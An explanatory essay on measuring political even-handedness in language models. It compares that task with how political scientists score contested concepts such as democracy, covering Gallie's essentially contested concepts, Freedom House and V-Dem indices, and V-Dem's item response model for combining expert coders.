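# Measuring political even-handedness in language models when the categories are contested

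## What is political even-handedness, and why are its categories disputed?

Political even-handedness in a language model means treating requests and views from opposing political sides with equal engagement and quality. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they write text in reply to a user's request (the prompt). Even-handedness is one of several ways to define freedom from political bias. In July 2025 the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and developers now tune their models against tests of neutrality, as Stray, Yang and colleagues recount in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026). Anyone who builds such a test has to decide what counts as biased, neutral, left or right, and people on different sides disagree about all of these.

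Suppose a user asks a model whether Singapore's government is authoritarian. Singapore holds regular elections in which opposition parties win seats, and one party has won every general election since independence in 1965. Someone who calls a government authoritarian only when voters have no legal means of removing it will answer no. Someone who also expects a free press, or a real chance that the ruling party could lose, may well answer yes. These two people can agree on every fact about Singapore and still disagree about what "authoritarian" means. They can also disagree about whether the model should give a verdict, set out the case on each side, report what rating organisations have concluded, or decline to answer. A supporter of the government and an exiled critic may consider different replies fair.

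### One answer under several definitions

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as impartiality, "not favoring some political viewpoints over others", and equates it with the absence of bias. The definition does not specify what counts as favouring. Slant is a narrower notion. It is the degree to which an answer favours one side, as judged by a stated method, such as asking readers whether the answer helps Democrats or Republicans. Even-handedness concerns how a model treats the two sides relative to each other. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes it as equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis for opposing viewpoints. Anthropic, which develops Claude, tests for it with paired prompts that make requests on the same topic from opposing sides.

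These definitions give different results on the Singapore question. A refusal has no slant, and Fisher and colleagues list refusal among their practical approximations to neutrality. Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer by the approval it wins from both sides, and they point out that a refusal can have no slant and still fail, because some other answer would please both sides more. A model also fails on even-handedness if it refuses to criticise the government but agrees to praise it, even though the refusal, read alone, takes no side.

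A forceful essay arguing that Singapore is authoritarian, written at a user's request, can pass a test of even-handedness even though most readers would call it slanted. It passes if the model writes an equally good essay for the defence. The grading instructions in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) mark down a long survey of both positions that ends by saying the matter "remains a significant debate", although this looks like the safest response. They class it as "verdict avoidance" and penalise its lack of substance.

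Published results show the same divergence. In Anthropic's comparison of six models, Llama 4 scored lowest on even-handedness, at 66%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 97%. Yet 31% of Llama 4's answers acknowledged opposing views, a larger share than for Gemini. Part of Llama 4's low score also depends on the grader, the language model that scores the answers. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a subsample of 250 prompts, and *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders' scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request.

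Fisher and colleagues conclude that full neutrality is impossible. They argue that the moderate views between left and right are themselves a political position, and that staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. They also find neutrality hard to judge by consequences, because an answer's effects are uncertain, or by intent, because anyone's intent is difficult to know. They therefore follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Their argument is persuasive against the possibility of an answer that is neutral in every sense at once, but much weaker against one that is neutral in a single stated sense, which is all a test can measure. Which sense to use remains an open question. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, from Brookings, finds no widely accepted definition across disciplines, and Anthropic concedes the same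 about political bias.

### Essentially contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) offers an explanation of why disputes like these persist among people who are neither confused nor dishonest. He describes a class of concepts whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". His main example is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. Each team has its own style, such as relying on speed, direction or spin. There are no points, judges or end of season, and each team's supporters call their team "the champions", meaning that it plays the game best. All the teams learned the game by imitating the same admired predecessor, but each values a different feature of that predecessor's play most.

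Gallie draws seven conditions from this. The concept must be appraisive, so that applying it credits something with an achievement. The achievement must be internally complex, and it must allow rival descriptions that rank its parts differently. It must also be open, meaning that new circumstances can change what counts as achieving it. Each party must know that others contest its use of the concept and must have some grasp of their criteria. These five conditions define contested concepts, and Gallie adds two more to distinguish them from confusions in which people use one word for two unrelated things. The users must all defer to a common exemplar, and it must be plausible that their rivalry sustains or improves what the exemplar achieved.

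Democracy is one of Gallie's main examples of an essentially contested concept. It may mean primarily the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of every citizen to reach political office, or continuous participation by citizens at all levels. People in the Western tradition commonly treat the first as an absolute requirement. Gallie thought that claim was confused, and noted that some governments insist they are democratic while denying citizens free elections on the Western pattern. The exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, which many movements trace to the French Revolution. Gallie doubted that democracy met his seventh condition, that competition over a concept helps to sustain or develop the exemplar's achievement, since competition over the word might simply inflame existing conflicts. "Authoritarian" is a term of reproach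 and doesn't name an achievement, but its meaning is disputed too, because speakers mostly use it to deny that a government is democratic.

Political neutrality meets the first five conditions fairly well. The sixth is harder to meet because a judge, a public broadcaster and an encyclopedia all have some claim to be the exemplar of neutrality, and they work by different rules. Gallie had the same difficulty with art, which has several independent traditions, and accepted an approximate fit.

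The standard objection to Gallie's account is that it makes every such dispute impossible to resolve. Gallie grants that no general principle can decide which use is best, and later critics, including the political philosopher John Gray, inferred that one use would then be as good as another. Gallie had anticipated this objection. He imagines a wavering supporter of one team who watches a rival play superbly and sees more clearly what was admirable in the exemplar. The supporter changes sides, which is reasonable given what they already knew and valued. Committed supporters of other teams can also see the merit of the performance without changing sides. Some arguments about a contested concept can therefore be better than others, even if none ever settles the dispute.

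This reply defends the debate as rational, but it gives little help to a researcher who needs a single definition. *Essential Contestants, Essential Contests* (2017) raises a different objection, that Gallie's list of properties is inadequate for democracy and that scholars would learn more from the people who contest the concept, above all social movements.

### Vague, continuous and contested

A precise definition can remove a word's vagueness, but it cannot by itself settle a dispute over a contested concept. Competent speakers hesitate over whether some people are "tall", and a researcher can end that hesitation by defining "tall" as over 185 centimetres without rejecting anyone's view. If the researcher defines "democratic" as having competitive elections, those who put participation first will object that the researcher has decided the matter against them. Contested concepts are usually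 vague as well, and Gallie calls democracy "extremely vague", though not hopelessly so.

A concept can come in degrees without being contested. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) observe in *Measurement and Fairness* that height is continuous and hardly anyone disputes it. Researchers still have to make some choices, such as whether to count shoes or whether to use sitting height for a wheelchair user. After that, each reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings converges on the true height.

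That convergence depends on all the readings measuring the same quantity. Suppose half of a panel rates how easily voters can remove a government and the other half rates how many citizens take part in politics. The panel's average will approach the midpoint of two different quantities. Adding more raters in the same proportions only makes the estimate of that midpoint more precise.

### From concept to score

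Political science's standard way of separating these problems comes from *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), which distinguishes four levels, illustrated here for governments and for models.

| Level | Rating a government | Testing a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "democracy" | Everything people mean by political fairness |
| Systematised concept | Voters can remove the government in competitive elections | Equal depth, engagement and quality for both sides |
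| Indicator | A question to experts on whether opposition parties could campaign freely | A grader's verdict on a pair of answers |
| Score | A number for one country in one year | 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

A researcher moves down the table by choosing an explicit definition (conceptualisation), devising indicators for it (operationalisation) and using them to score cases. If the scores are surprising, the researcher may go back up the table to revise an indicator or even the definition.

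In this scheme, validity is how well the scores capture the systematised concept. Adcock and Collier treat disputes over the background concept as important but separate. A critic who says elections are the wrong thing to look for disputes the second row, while one who says the experts misjudged the elections disputes the third or fourth. Evidence about the elections can settle the complaint about the experts.

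The choice in the second row is real but limited. "Democracy" has several possible meanings, while "triangle" in practice has one, but Adcock and Collier warn against concluding that "everything is up for grabs". At any time, researchers in a field recognise a fairly stable range of meanings, and a researcher who goes outside it risks being dismissed. Adcock and Collier also warn against claiming that the background concept rules out every definition except one's own, and against stopping at a one-sentence definition.

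Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent ratings agree. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness, though teaching ability rarely changes that fast. Random error of this kind lowers reliability, while systematic error lowers validity. Some methodologists hold that a measure must be reliable to be valid, but others allow that noisy scores may still be right on average.

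A highly reliable measure is not necessarily valid. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gives an example using the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places respondents on an economic axis and a social one. A model that always picks the first option, "Strongly Disagree", scores about 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis every time, which is a markedly authoritarian position. The score comes entirely from how the test presents its items and options, so it is not evidence of the model's politics.

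Giving graders an explicit systematised concept may not change their scores much. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) gave its graders an eight-part definition of a neutral article, which includes presenting significant viewpoints proportionally and not stating seriously contested assertions as facts. When the researchers removed the definition and reran 100 pairs of articles, 86.25% of the ratings stayed exactly the same and 95.8% did not flip between positive and negative. Most likely, the graders had already learned a similar definition in training. Writing the definition down still lets readers see that its eight points closely resemble Wikipedia's own neutrality policy, which is awkward because Wikipedia is one of the two encyclopedias being compared.

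### How the framework reached AI

Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas to computer science through the debate over algorithmic fairness, and they call fairness essentially contested. Their central case is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Julia Angwin and colleagues showed that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending in both groups. Later papers proved that a system like COMPAS cannot satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides were defending different ideas of fairness, and that the people most affected by this choice of values could not see it behind the mathematics.

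To make such mismatches visible, they propose checking reliability by repeated measurement and validity under seven headings:

- whether scores look plausible (face validity)
- whether the measure covers the concept, including any dispute over its meaning (content)
- whether it agrees with established measures of the same thing (convergent)
- whether it avoids picking up other things (discriminant)
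- whether it predicts related facts (predictive)
- whether it bears out hypotheses about the concept (hypothesis)
- what follows from using it (consequential)

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, apply a version of the four levels to systems that generate text. They object that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, supplied only loose definitions, so the paid online workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Writing an explicit definition before building the instrument would also let people without technical training debate that definition, which is hard for them to do once it exists only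 as code and scoring rules.

For *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), researchers interviewed senior experts and turned their standards for political neutrality into a four-level flowchart. It first sorts prompts by type, then applies different rules to each type, and ends in a verdict of "approximate neutrality". The researchers do not claim that their definitions are the only or best ones. The flowchart doesn't prove that the experts chose well, but it lets readers who disagree identify which choice they object to.

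### Countries and models as cases

Rating political regimes is a useful comparison because it poses a very similar problem. "Democratic" and "unbiased" are both terms of praise with several defensible meanings, and researchers cannot look up the true score for either. Political scientists have decades of practice at rating regimes, and projects such as V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) publish scores built from the judgements of many experts.

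The comparison with regime research is weakest in what the raters judge. Regime researchers usually rate a country in a particular year, such as Singapore in 2015. Experts may know different things about that year, but they all judge the same past, whereas a model's answers change with the wording of the question. *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI* (2025) gave ChatGPT and Gemini a political compass test in 14 languages. Both leaned left-liberal overall, but their positions varied with the language, and ChatGPT's Persian results differed enough from the rest to form a separate cluster. *Clash of Languages* (2026) also found that models' political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. Anthropic adds that the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, can appreciably change the results, and that each run of its test generates new answers.

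Testers of models must therefore choose which prompts, languages and settings the score is supposed to cover, a choice that regime researchers mostly inherit. Wallach and colleagues note that this choice traditionally sits outside the four levels because social scientists often start from a fixed set of data. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, drawn mainly from American politics, and gave every pair equal weight regardless of its importance to the public. A different mixture could change how the same models rank. Testers do have the advantage of being able to ask a model the same question a thousand times, whereas regime researchers cannot rerun a year of a country's politics, such as 2015 in Singapore.

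## How is a disputed concept such as democracy turned into a score?

People who rate governments disagree first about how much belongs in the definition of democracy. The narrowest definitions cover only elections. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called a system democratic if would-be leaders have to win office by competing for votes, and the political scientists Seymour Martin Lipset and Samuel Huntington largely followed him. Adam Przeworski and his co-authors added a test of turnover. They do not count a country as a democracy if its ruling party has never lost an election, because nobody knows whether that party would leave office after losing one. Singapore fails this test even if officials count the votes honestly.

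A minimal definition of democracy relies on facts that coders can check, such as whether an opposition party took office. It also lets researchers study other questions, such as whether democracies protect minorities better than other regimes do. If minority protection were part of the definition, the answer would have to be yes.

Robert Dahl, whose account of "polyarchy" (1971) underlies much later measurement, listed eight institutional guarantees. Bollen and Paxton (2000), in *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy*, sort them into democratic rule, such as the right to vote, and political liberties, such as free expression and the freedom to form organisations. The argument for including liberties is that an election is hardly a contest if the opposition cannot organise or reach voters. Liberals, who fear a tyranny of the majority, also require courts and legislatures that can restrain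 the executive. Participatory democrats want citizens to be active between elections. Egalitarians argue that gross inequalities of income, health or education prevent people from using the political rights they hold on paper. Each added requirement demands more judgement from coders and makes it harder to tell from a low overall score what is wrong.

### Polity and Freedom House

The Polity project, run by the Center for Systemic Peace, uses a fairly minimal definition of democracy. Its coders use a written manual to classify how a country chooses its chief executive, what constrains that executive, and how open political competition is. Each category carries a fixed weight, and the weights add up to a score between −10 and +10. Polity does not score who has the right to vote, so the United States received high marks long before women could vote there. Bollen and Paxton also point out that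 some of the categories have no obvious order. One item distinguishes election, hereditary succession and two mixtures of methods, and it is unclear which mixture is more democratic.

Polity lowered its score for the United States from +10 in 2015 to +5 in 2020, below its threshold for a democracy, according to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*. The project has lacked consistent funding in recent years and no longer publishes annual updates.

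Freedom House, an American organisation that has rated countries since 1972, measures freedom rather than democracy, though researchers often use its scores for both. Its analysts answer 10 questions on political rights and 15 on civil liberties, each worth 0 to 4 points. They then defend their proposed scores at regional review meetings with staff and outside advisers. The published score is a consensus for which the staff take final responsibility (Freedom House, 2026), and it doesn't show how much the participants disagreed.

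Even simple addition involves a choice of weights. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) counts every question equally in its total out of 100, which gives civil liberties 60% of the points. For a country's overall status, however, it weights political rights and civil liberties equally, so each political rights question counts one and a half times as much as a civil liberties question.

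### V-Dem, from experts to indices

V-Dem begins from the position that no consensus exists on what democracy means beyond rule by the people. Its researchers found seven principles in the literature, as Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *V-Dem Methodology v16*, describe. V-Dem publishes separate indices for five of them:

- electoral: competitive elections hold rulers responsive to citizens, in Dahl's sense
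- liberal: law, courts and legislature protect individuals and minorities from the state
- participatory: citizens take part directly, in civil society and referendums as well as elections
- deliberative: respectful, reasoned argument about the public good precedes decisions
- egalitarian: all groups can make equal use of their political rights

These broad principles break down into 531 narrow indicators. Research assistants code the factual ones, and country experts rate the ones that need judgement. For example, a research assistant can look up whether a legislature has the legal power to investigate the executive, but an expert has to assess whether it does so in practice.

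For each country, V-Dem draws up a list of 100 to 200 possible experts and tries to recruit at least five for every indicator and year. According to *The Methodology of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem)* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2018), three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents, partly to avoid a Western bias. Close ties to a party or to senior officials disqualify a candidate. If impartial experts are hard to find, V-Dem looks for a group with varied political views instead. Experts work separately, rate only the subjects they know, and state how confident they are in each rating. V-Dem keeps their names secret because some governments might punish them and others might try to influence them.

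*A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Baron, Blair and colleagues, 2024) quotes one question put to experts, "is there media bias against opposition parties or candidates?" The expert chooses one of five worded answers. The lowest is for media that report only on the official party or candidates. The second highest is for media that cover the opposition more or less impartially but give the governing party too much attention. The highest is for media that cover all newsworthy parties more or less impartially and in proportion to their newsworthiness. This question is much narrower than whether a country is democratic, but experts can still disagree about which parties are newsworthy.

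A statistical model combines the experts' ratings into one estimate per indicator, with a margin of uncertainty. V-Dem then groups related indicators and uses factor analysis, which estimates what the indicators in a group have in common, to score things like clean elections or freedom of expression. Fixed formulas then combine these scores into an overall score for democracy.

The electoral index has five parts, each between 0 and 1: elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. If each part is a necessary condition of democracy, the right rule is to multiply them, since a zero anywhere then makes the whole zero. If strength in one part can make up for weakness in another, the right rule is to average them. Coppedge and colleagues think there is something in both views:

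electoral index = ½ × (product of the five parts) + ½ × (weighted average of the five parts)

In the average, elected officials and suffrage each have a weight of one eighth and the other three a quarter each, because a government can satisfy the first two largely on paper. Suppose half of all adults cannot vote and everything else is perfect. The product is 0.5 and the average is 0.94, so the index, halfway between them, is 0.72. The index includes the average for cases like Switzerland before 1971, where women could not vote in national elections but could organise and protest. Coppedge and colleagues argue that Mussolini's Italy was less democratic than Switzerland because those who could not vote also lacked these freedoms.

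The choice of formula affects the level of the scores more than their order. Scores from V-Dem's formula correlate at 0.94 to 0.99 with those from the alternatives its researchers tried, including pure multiplication and pure averaging, but the more multiplicative formulas produce scores closer to zero.

For each of the other four indices, V-Dem combines the electoral index with a component that contains only what is distinctive about that principle:

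index = 0.25P + 0.25C + 0.5PC

Here C is the component and P is the electoral index raised to the power 1.585. The exponent was chosen so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect component score gets exactly 0.5 overall.

### Singapore and the United States in 2025

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) provides the component scores and the electoral and liberal indices below. The other full indices are calculated from the published components using the formula, so V-Dem's own estimates may differ slightly.

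| Principle | Singapore, component | Singapore, full index | United States, component | United States, full index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electoral | – | 0.43 | – | 0.74 |
| Liberal | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian | 0.79 | about 0.37 | 0.57 | about 0.47 |
| Participatory | 0.14 | about 0.12 | 0.64 | about 0.51 |
| Deliberative | 0.75 | about 0.35 | 0.61 | about 0.50 |

Singapore scores higher on three of the four components, although only its egalitarian lead is clearly larger than the uncertainty. The United States still scores higher on every full index because of how the formula uses the electoral score. Even if Singapore's egalitarian component were perfect, its electoral score would limit its egalitarian index to about 0.45, which is below the American figure. V-Dem defends this choice on the ground that there can be no democracy without elections. Someone who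 thinks equality matters more than electoral competition will reject the formula even if they accept every expert rating used in it.

Projects can also differ about the same year. Between 2024 and 2025, Freedom House lowered the United States' score from 84 to 81 out of 100, while V-Dem lowered it from 0.75 to 0.57 on its liberal index but only from 0.84 to 0.74 on its electoral index. V-Dem's experts recorded the largest declines in checks on the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression, and the first two matter far more to the liberal index than to the electoral one. V-Dem also rates election-specific indicators only in election years, so the 2025 electoral index reused ratings of the 2024 vote, which limited how far it could fall.

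The contrast with Freedom House is probably partly due to arithmetic. Freedom House adds up 25 questions, so a steep fall on a few of them lowers the total by at most a few points each, whereas V-Dem's formula multiplies as well as adds. But the two projects also use different questions and coders, and it is impossible to tell from the totals alone how much each factor contributes. V-Dem's own range for the American liberal score, 0.51 to 0.62, is too narrow to account for the drop.

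### Has Freedom House favoured America's friends?

Critics have long accused Freedom House of rating American allies too generously. Researchers have compared its ratings with those of other organizations because there are no true scores to check them against.

Bollen and Paxton used eight indicators for 1972 to 1988 from three sources: Raymond Gastil, who produced Freedom House's ratings at the time, Leonard Sussman, who rated press freedom there, and Arthur Banks, who compiled a separate archive. They treated each rating as a sum of three things:

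rating = effect of democracy + effect of the judge + random error

Each judge had rated several aspects of democracy, so Bollen and Paxton could estimate how far a judge's ratings moved together for reasons other than democracy itself. A model that included these judge effects fitted the data better in every year than one without them. The effects were modest for Freedom House, where about 94% of the variation in Gastil's political rights scores reflected democratic rule and roughly 10% of the variation in the civil liberties scores came from the judge. For one of Banks's indicators, nearly 40% of the variation came from the judge.

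Bollen and Paxton then asked which countries each judge had favoured. With other traits held constant, Gastil's judge effect was 1.16 standard deviations lower for Marxist-Leninist countries in 1972 and 0.38 lower by 1988. It tended to be higher for Christian countries and, in several years, for monarchies. Banks leaned the other way, favouring Marxist-Leninist countries by 0.8 standard deviations or more in the 1980s. A lack of news about a country did not explain the pattern. These leanings were stable from year to year, so they made the ratings look more reliable without making them more valid. Bollen and Paxton suggested that panels of judges with diverse outlooks might reduce the problem.

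Their study looked at traits of countries, but the accusation concerns relations with Washington. Steiner tested it more directly in *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores*, using other democracy indices as benchmarks and measuring how far Freedom House's scores departed from them. Some departures are expected because the indices define democracy differently, but they should not be related to a country's ties to the United States. Steiner therefore checked whether they were related to voting in the UN General Assembly, shared alliances, American aid and diplomatic contacts.

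For the years up to 1988, Steiner found strong and consistent evidence that countries closer to the United States received better Freedom House scores than the benchmarks warranted. For the later period, the estimates were less consistent and gave only weak evidence of a bias. Most of the later data end in 2000, so they are poor evidence about Freedom House today. Freedom House has since changed its questions. Starting with its 2018 edition, it dropped a question that gave points to traditional monarchies for consulting the public.

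Steiner considers whether the pattern could arise because the United States befriends democracies and Freedom House was right where the other indices were wrong. He finds this implausible because the pattern appears against several benchmarks and with several measures of closeness. He acknowledges that his method cannot detect a bias that all the indices share.

It also cannot settle a complaint about the definition itself. Hudson Institute's *Freedom House Turns Partisan* objects that Freedom House treats disputed policies on immigration, labour relations and marriage as questions of human rights. Even perfectly impartial coders would not resolve this objection, because it concerns the definition they were given.

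### Several definitions side by side

The lesson for any contested concept is to publish scores under several explicit definitions, along with the indicators and formulas used to calculate them. A reader who rejects V-Dem's emphasis on elections can use the egalitarian component alone, but would have to accept or reject a single total as a whole. Coppedge and colleagues expect readers to select components this way and compare their data to a Lego set.

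The list of measures is itself a choice, however. V-Dem identified seven principles of democracy but could not find a defensible way to fully measure two of them, the majoritarian and the consensual. The majoritarian principle holds that a majority must be able to carry out its will, and the consensual principle holds that a majority must not disregard minorities. Someone who thinks democracy is above all majority rule will therefore find only a partial measure of it in V-Dem's data.

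Users also still pick the definition that suits them. Singapore's government could truthfully cite the country's rank of 36th out of 179 on V-Dem's egalitarian component, while an exiled critic could cite its rank of 167th on the participatory one. Most people will not look at five indices. V-Dem's annual report centres on the liberal index, and Pew Research Center used the same index to compare democracy in the United States and other rich countries.

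## How does a statistical model combine coders who disagree?

Before V-Dem calculates an index, it has to combine the ratings of about five experts into one estimate for each indicator, country and year. In one question, experts rate freedom from political killings, which V-Dem defines as killings by the state or its agents, without due process of law, to eliminate political opponents. They choose one of five answers for how far public authorities respect this freedom: "not" if killings are systematic and top leaders typically approve them, "weakly" if killings are frequent, "somewhat" if they are occasional, "mostly" if there are a few isolated cases, and "fully" if there are none.

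Governments often hide such killings, so the experts have to judge from incomplete evidence. They also have to decide where "isolated" ends and "occasional" begins. V-Dem accepts that two experts who perceive the same level of freedom may still rate it differently, one choosing "somewhat" and the other "weakly".

*IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data* (Marquardt and Pemstein 2018) shows that experts on Russia never all agreed on how systematic killings were in any year between 1900 and 2015. Yet all but one of them rated killings as more systematic under Stalin than in the Tsarist era or late communism. They largely agreed about when the killings got worse but disagreed about how bad they were in absolute terms. One would expect this pattern if coders see much the same history but use the scale differently, which methodologists call differential item functioning.

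In another example from V-Dem's historical data, separate experts rate the nineteenth century and also the years from 1900 to 1920, so that V-Dem can compare them with its other coders. Many of them rated those two decades higher than the experts on the twentieth century did. This is probably because most countries did worse before 1900, so 1910 looks good to someone who has just rated 1850.

Averaging the ratings ignores these differences in scale use. V-Dem instead uses an ordinal item response model, a type of model psychologists developed for educational tests. *The V–Dem Measurement Model* (Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

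### From perception to rating

The model assumes that a country has a true level of freedom from political killings in a given year. This level is a latent variable, a quantity that nobody can observe directly, and it lies on a continuous scale with zero near the average case. Each coder perceives it with some error:

perceived value = true value + error

The coder then converts this perception into one of the five answers. To do so, the coder uses four personal thresholds, the points on the latent scale at which one answer gives way to the next. Numbering the answers from 1 to 5, the probability that a coder chooses answer k is

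Pr(rating = k) = F((τₖ − z) / σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) / σ)

- z is the true value for that country and year.
- τₖ is the coder's threshold between answer k and answer k + 1. The lowest answer has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit, so τ₀ is minus infinity and τ₅ is plus infinity.
- σ is the typical size of the coder's errors.
- F is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal error falls below a given number.

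The first term is the probability that the coder's perception falls below the upper threshold of answer k. The second is the probability that it falls below the lower threshold. Subtracting the second from the first gives the probability that it falls between the two thresholds. Each coder has their own thresholds and σ, but all coders of the same country and year share one z.

### Two coders who see the same thing

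Suppose the true value is 0.4 and each coder's errors have a standard deviation of 1. Coder A is lenient and moves from "somewhat" to "mostly" at 0.0, while Coder B is stricter and does so at 0.8. The probability that A answers "mostly" or higher is 1 − F(0.0 − 0.4), which is 0.66. For B it is 1 − F(0.8 − 0.4), or 0.34. If A's next threshold, between "mostly" and "fully", is at 1.0, then A answers exactly "mostly" with probability F(0.6) − F(−0.4) = 0.726 − 0.345 = 0.381.

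The difference matters most when lenient and strict coders rate different countries. Suppose many coders like A rate one country, many coders like B rate another, and the true value is 0.4 in both.

| | Country rated by coders like A | Country rated by coders like B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coders' threshold for "mostly" | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Share answering "mostly" or higher | 66% | 34% |
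| Estimate if everyone's threshold were 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Estimate using each panel's own threshold | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A plain average would give the first country a much higher score than the second, and an analyst who assumed a common threshold would place them 0.8 apart. The model recovers the same value for both countries if it has the right thresholds.

A and B may well rate the same country on opposite sides of the boundary. Averaging would treat this as a disagreement and put the country halfway between the two answers. Under the model, the ratings are consistent, because a lenient coder rates the country above the boundary and a strict one rates it below. The value that makes this pair of ratings most likely is exactly 0.4.

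Agreement can mislead in the same way. If the model starts by assuming that countries follow a standard normal distribution, a single rating of "mostly or higher" from A leads to an estimate of 0.56. The same rating from B leads to 0.84, because B's threshold for that rating is higher. Pemstein and colleagues point out that five coders who all answer "mostly" may still disagree about how far the authorities respect this freedom.

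### Coders who make larger errors

Thresholds account for systematic differences between coders. Coders also differ in how much random error they make, and the model handles this through the discrimination parameter, β, which is 1 divided by σ. The same formula can be written as

Pr(rating = k) = F(γₖ − βz) − F(γₖ₋₁ − βz)

where γ is the threshold divided by σ. A coder with a high β follows the true value closely, while the ratings of a coder whose β is near zero are essentially noise. Take two coders who both move from "somewhat" to "mostly" at 0.0. If a country improves from −1 to +1, a coder with a β of 1 becomes much more likely to answer "mostly" or higher, with the probability rising from 0.16 to 0.84. For a coder with a β of 0.25, it rises only from 0.40 to 0.60, so the second coder's rating reveals much less about the country.

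The model therefore gives precise coders more influence. If it knew what each coder had perceived, its estimate would be a weighted average:

estimate = (starting value + sum of weight × perception) / (1 + sum of weights)

The weights rise with β, and the starting value counts about as much as one coder with a β of 1. Only the ratings are observed, so the model uses simulation to estimate the perceptions, thresholds, discrimination parameters and true values together. V-Dem keeps 1,800 simulated sets of values for each indicator and publishes the median as its estimate, with a range that covers 68% of the simulated values.

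To avoid exaggerating this certainty, V-Dem treats any period in which no expert's rating of a country changes as a single observation. Its coding website lets an expert click and drag one rating across many years, so 50 identical ratings may reflect only one judgement. Many northern European countries have received constant top ratings since the Second World War, and counting every year separately would make their coders look very reliable.

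### Making thresholds comparable across countries

Coders of the same country usually rate the same long period, so the model can compare their thresholds. If coder A moves an improving country up to "mostly" before coder B does, A is probably more lenient. Comparing coders across countries is much harder because most experts rate only one country. If lenient coders rated only Norway and strict coders rated only Chile, no one could tell from their ratings whether Norway was better or its coders were more lenient.

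V-Dem reduces this problem by asking some experts to rate more than one country. A bridge coder rates a second country over a long period. According to V-Dem, this works best when the two countries have had very different histories, because the expert then uses more of the scale and reveals more thresholds. A lateral coder rates several other countries for a single year, usually 2012. This links the coder to many other experts, but lateral coders sometimes rated a country quite differently from its regular coders, which produced artificial jumps in the country's score. V-Dem now uses lateral ratings to estimate thresholds but not to calculate the country's score for that year.

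These links are uneven. For the question on political killings, Marquardt and Pemstein found that shared coders connected the typical country to 22 others in V-Dem's data at the time. About 4% of countries had no such connection, and 18% of individual observations had no direct link to another country.

Where links are sparse, the model relies on priors, which are assumptions set before any ratings are used. These priors place each coder's thresholds near the average for coders of the same country, and that average near a world average. Ratings from one bridge coder in Norway therefore also inform the estimates for other coders of Norway. V-Dem's researchers decided how tightly to cluster the thresholds after much experimentation, and they call their choice somewhat arbitrary.

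They also give each country and year a starting value based on the average rating, weighted by how confident the coders said they were. They first started every country at zero, but this gave poor results for countries with few links. In the Netherlands, for example, the estimate fell for 2013 and 2014, although those were the only years when every coder agreed that there were no political killings. The current approach in effect assumes that all coders use the scale alike until the data show otherwise. It gives more sensible results, but without links between countries the model can't correct for differences in strictness between their coders.

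### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can also compare coders using invented cases, since anyone can rate them. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) developed this method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The respondents then answered the same question about five fictional people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison, who is meant to have the most say, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks set to win. Moses, who is meant to have the least, cannot vote, thinks no one in government cares, and "suffers in silence".

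Because Moses's situation is the same for every respondent, differences in how people rate him reveal differences in how they use the scale. The simplest correction is to compare each person's self-rating with their own ratings of the vignettes. With three vignettes, the self-rating can fall in one of seven positions, from below the lowest vignette to above the highest. This position doesn't depend on how readily a respondent answers "a lot of say".

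In the raw answers, the 551 Mexican respondents reported less say in government than the 430 Chinese respondents, although Mexican voters had recently removed their long-ruling party in a free election. The correction reversed that order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of Moses.

No one can look up how much say a person really has, so this example depends on outside knowledge of the two countries. Eyesight provides a stronger test because it can be measured. People in Slovakia rated their sight as worse than people in China rated theirs, but did substantially better on an eye chart. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, reports that the vignette correction gave the same ranking as the eye chart.

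The method relies on two assumptions. The first, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that each person uses the scale in the same way for the real case and the invented ones. People who feel inferior to the characters might break this assumption by demanding more of themselves before claiming "a lot of say". An expert who has fled a government might also break it by judging that government more harshly than an identical one in a vignette.

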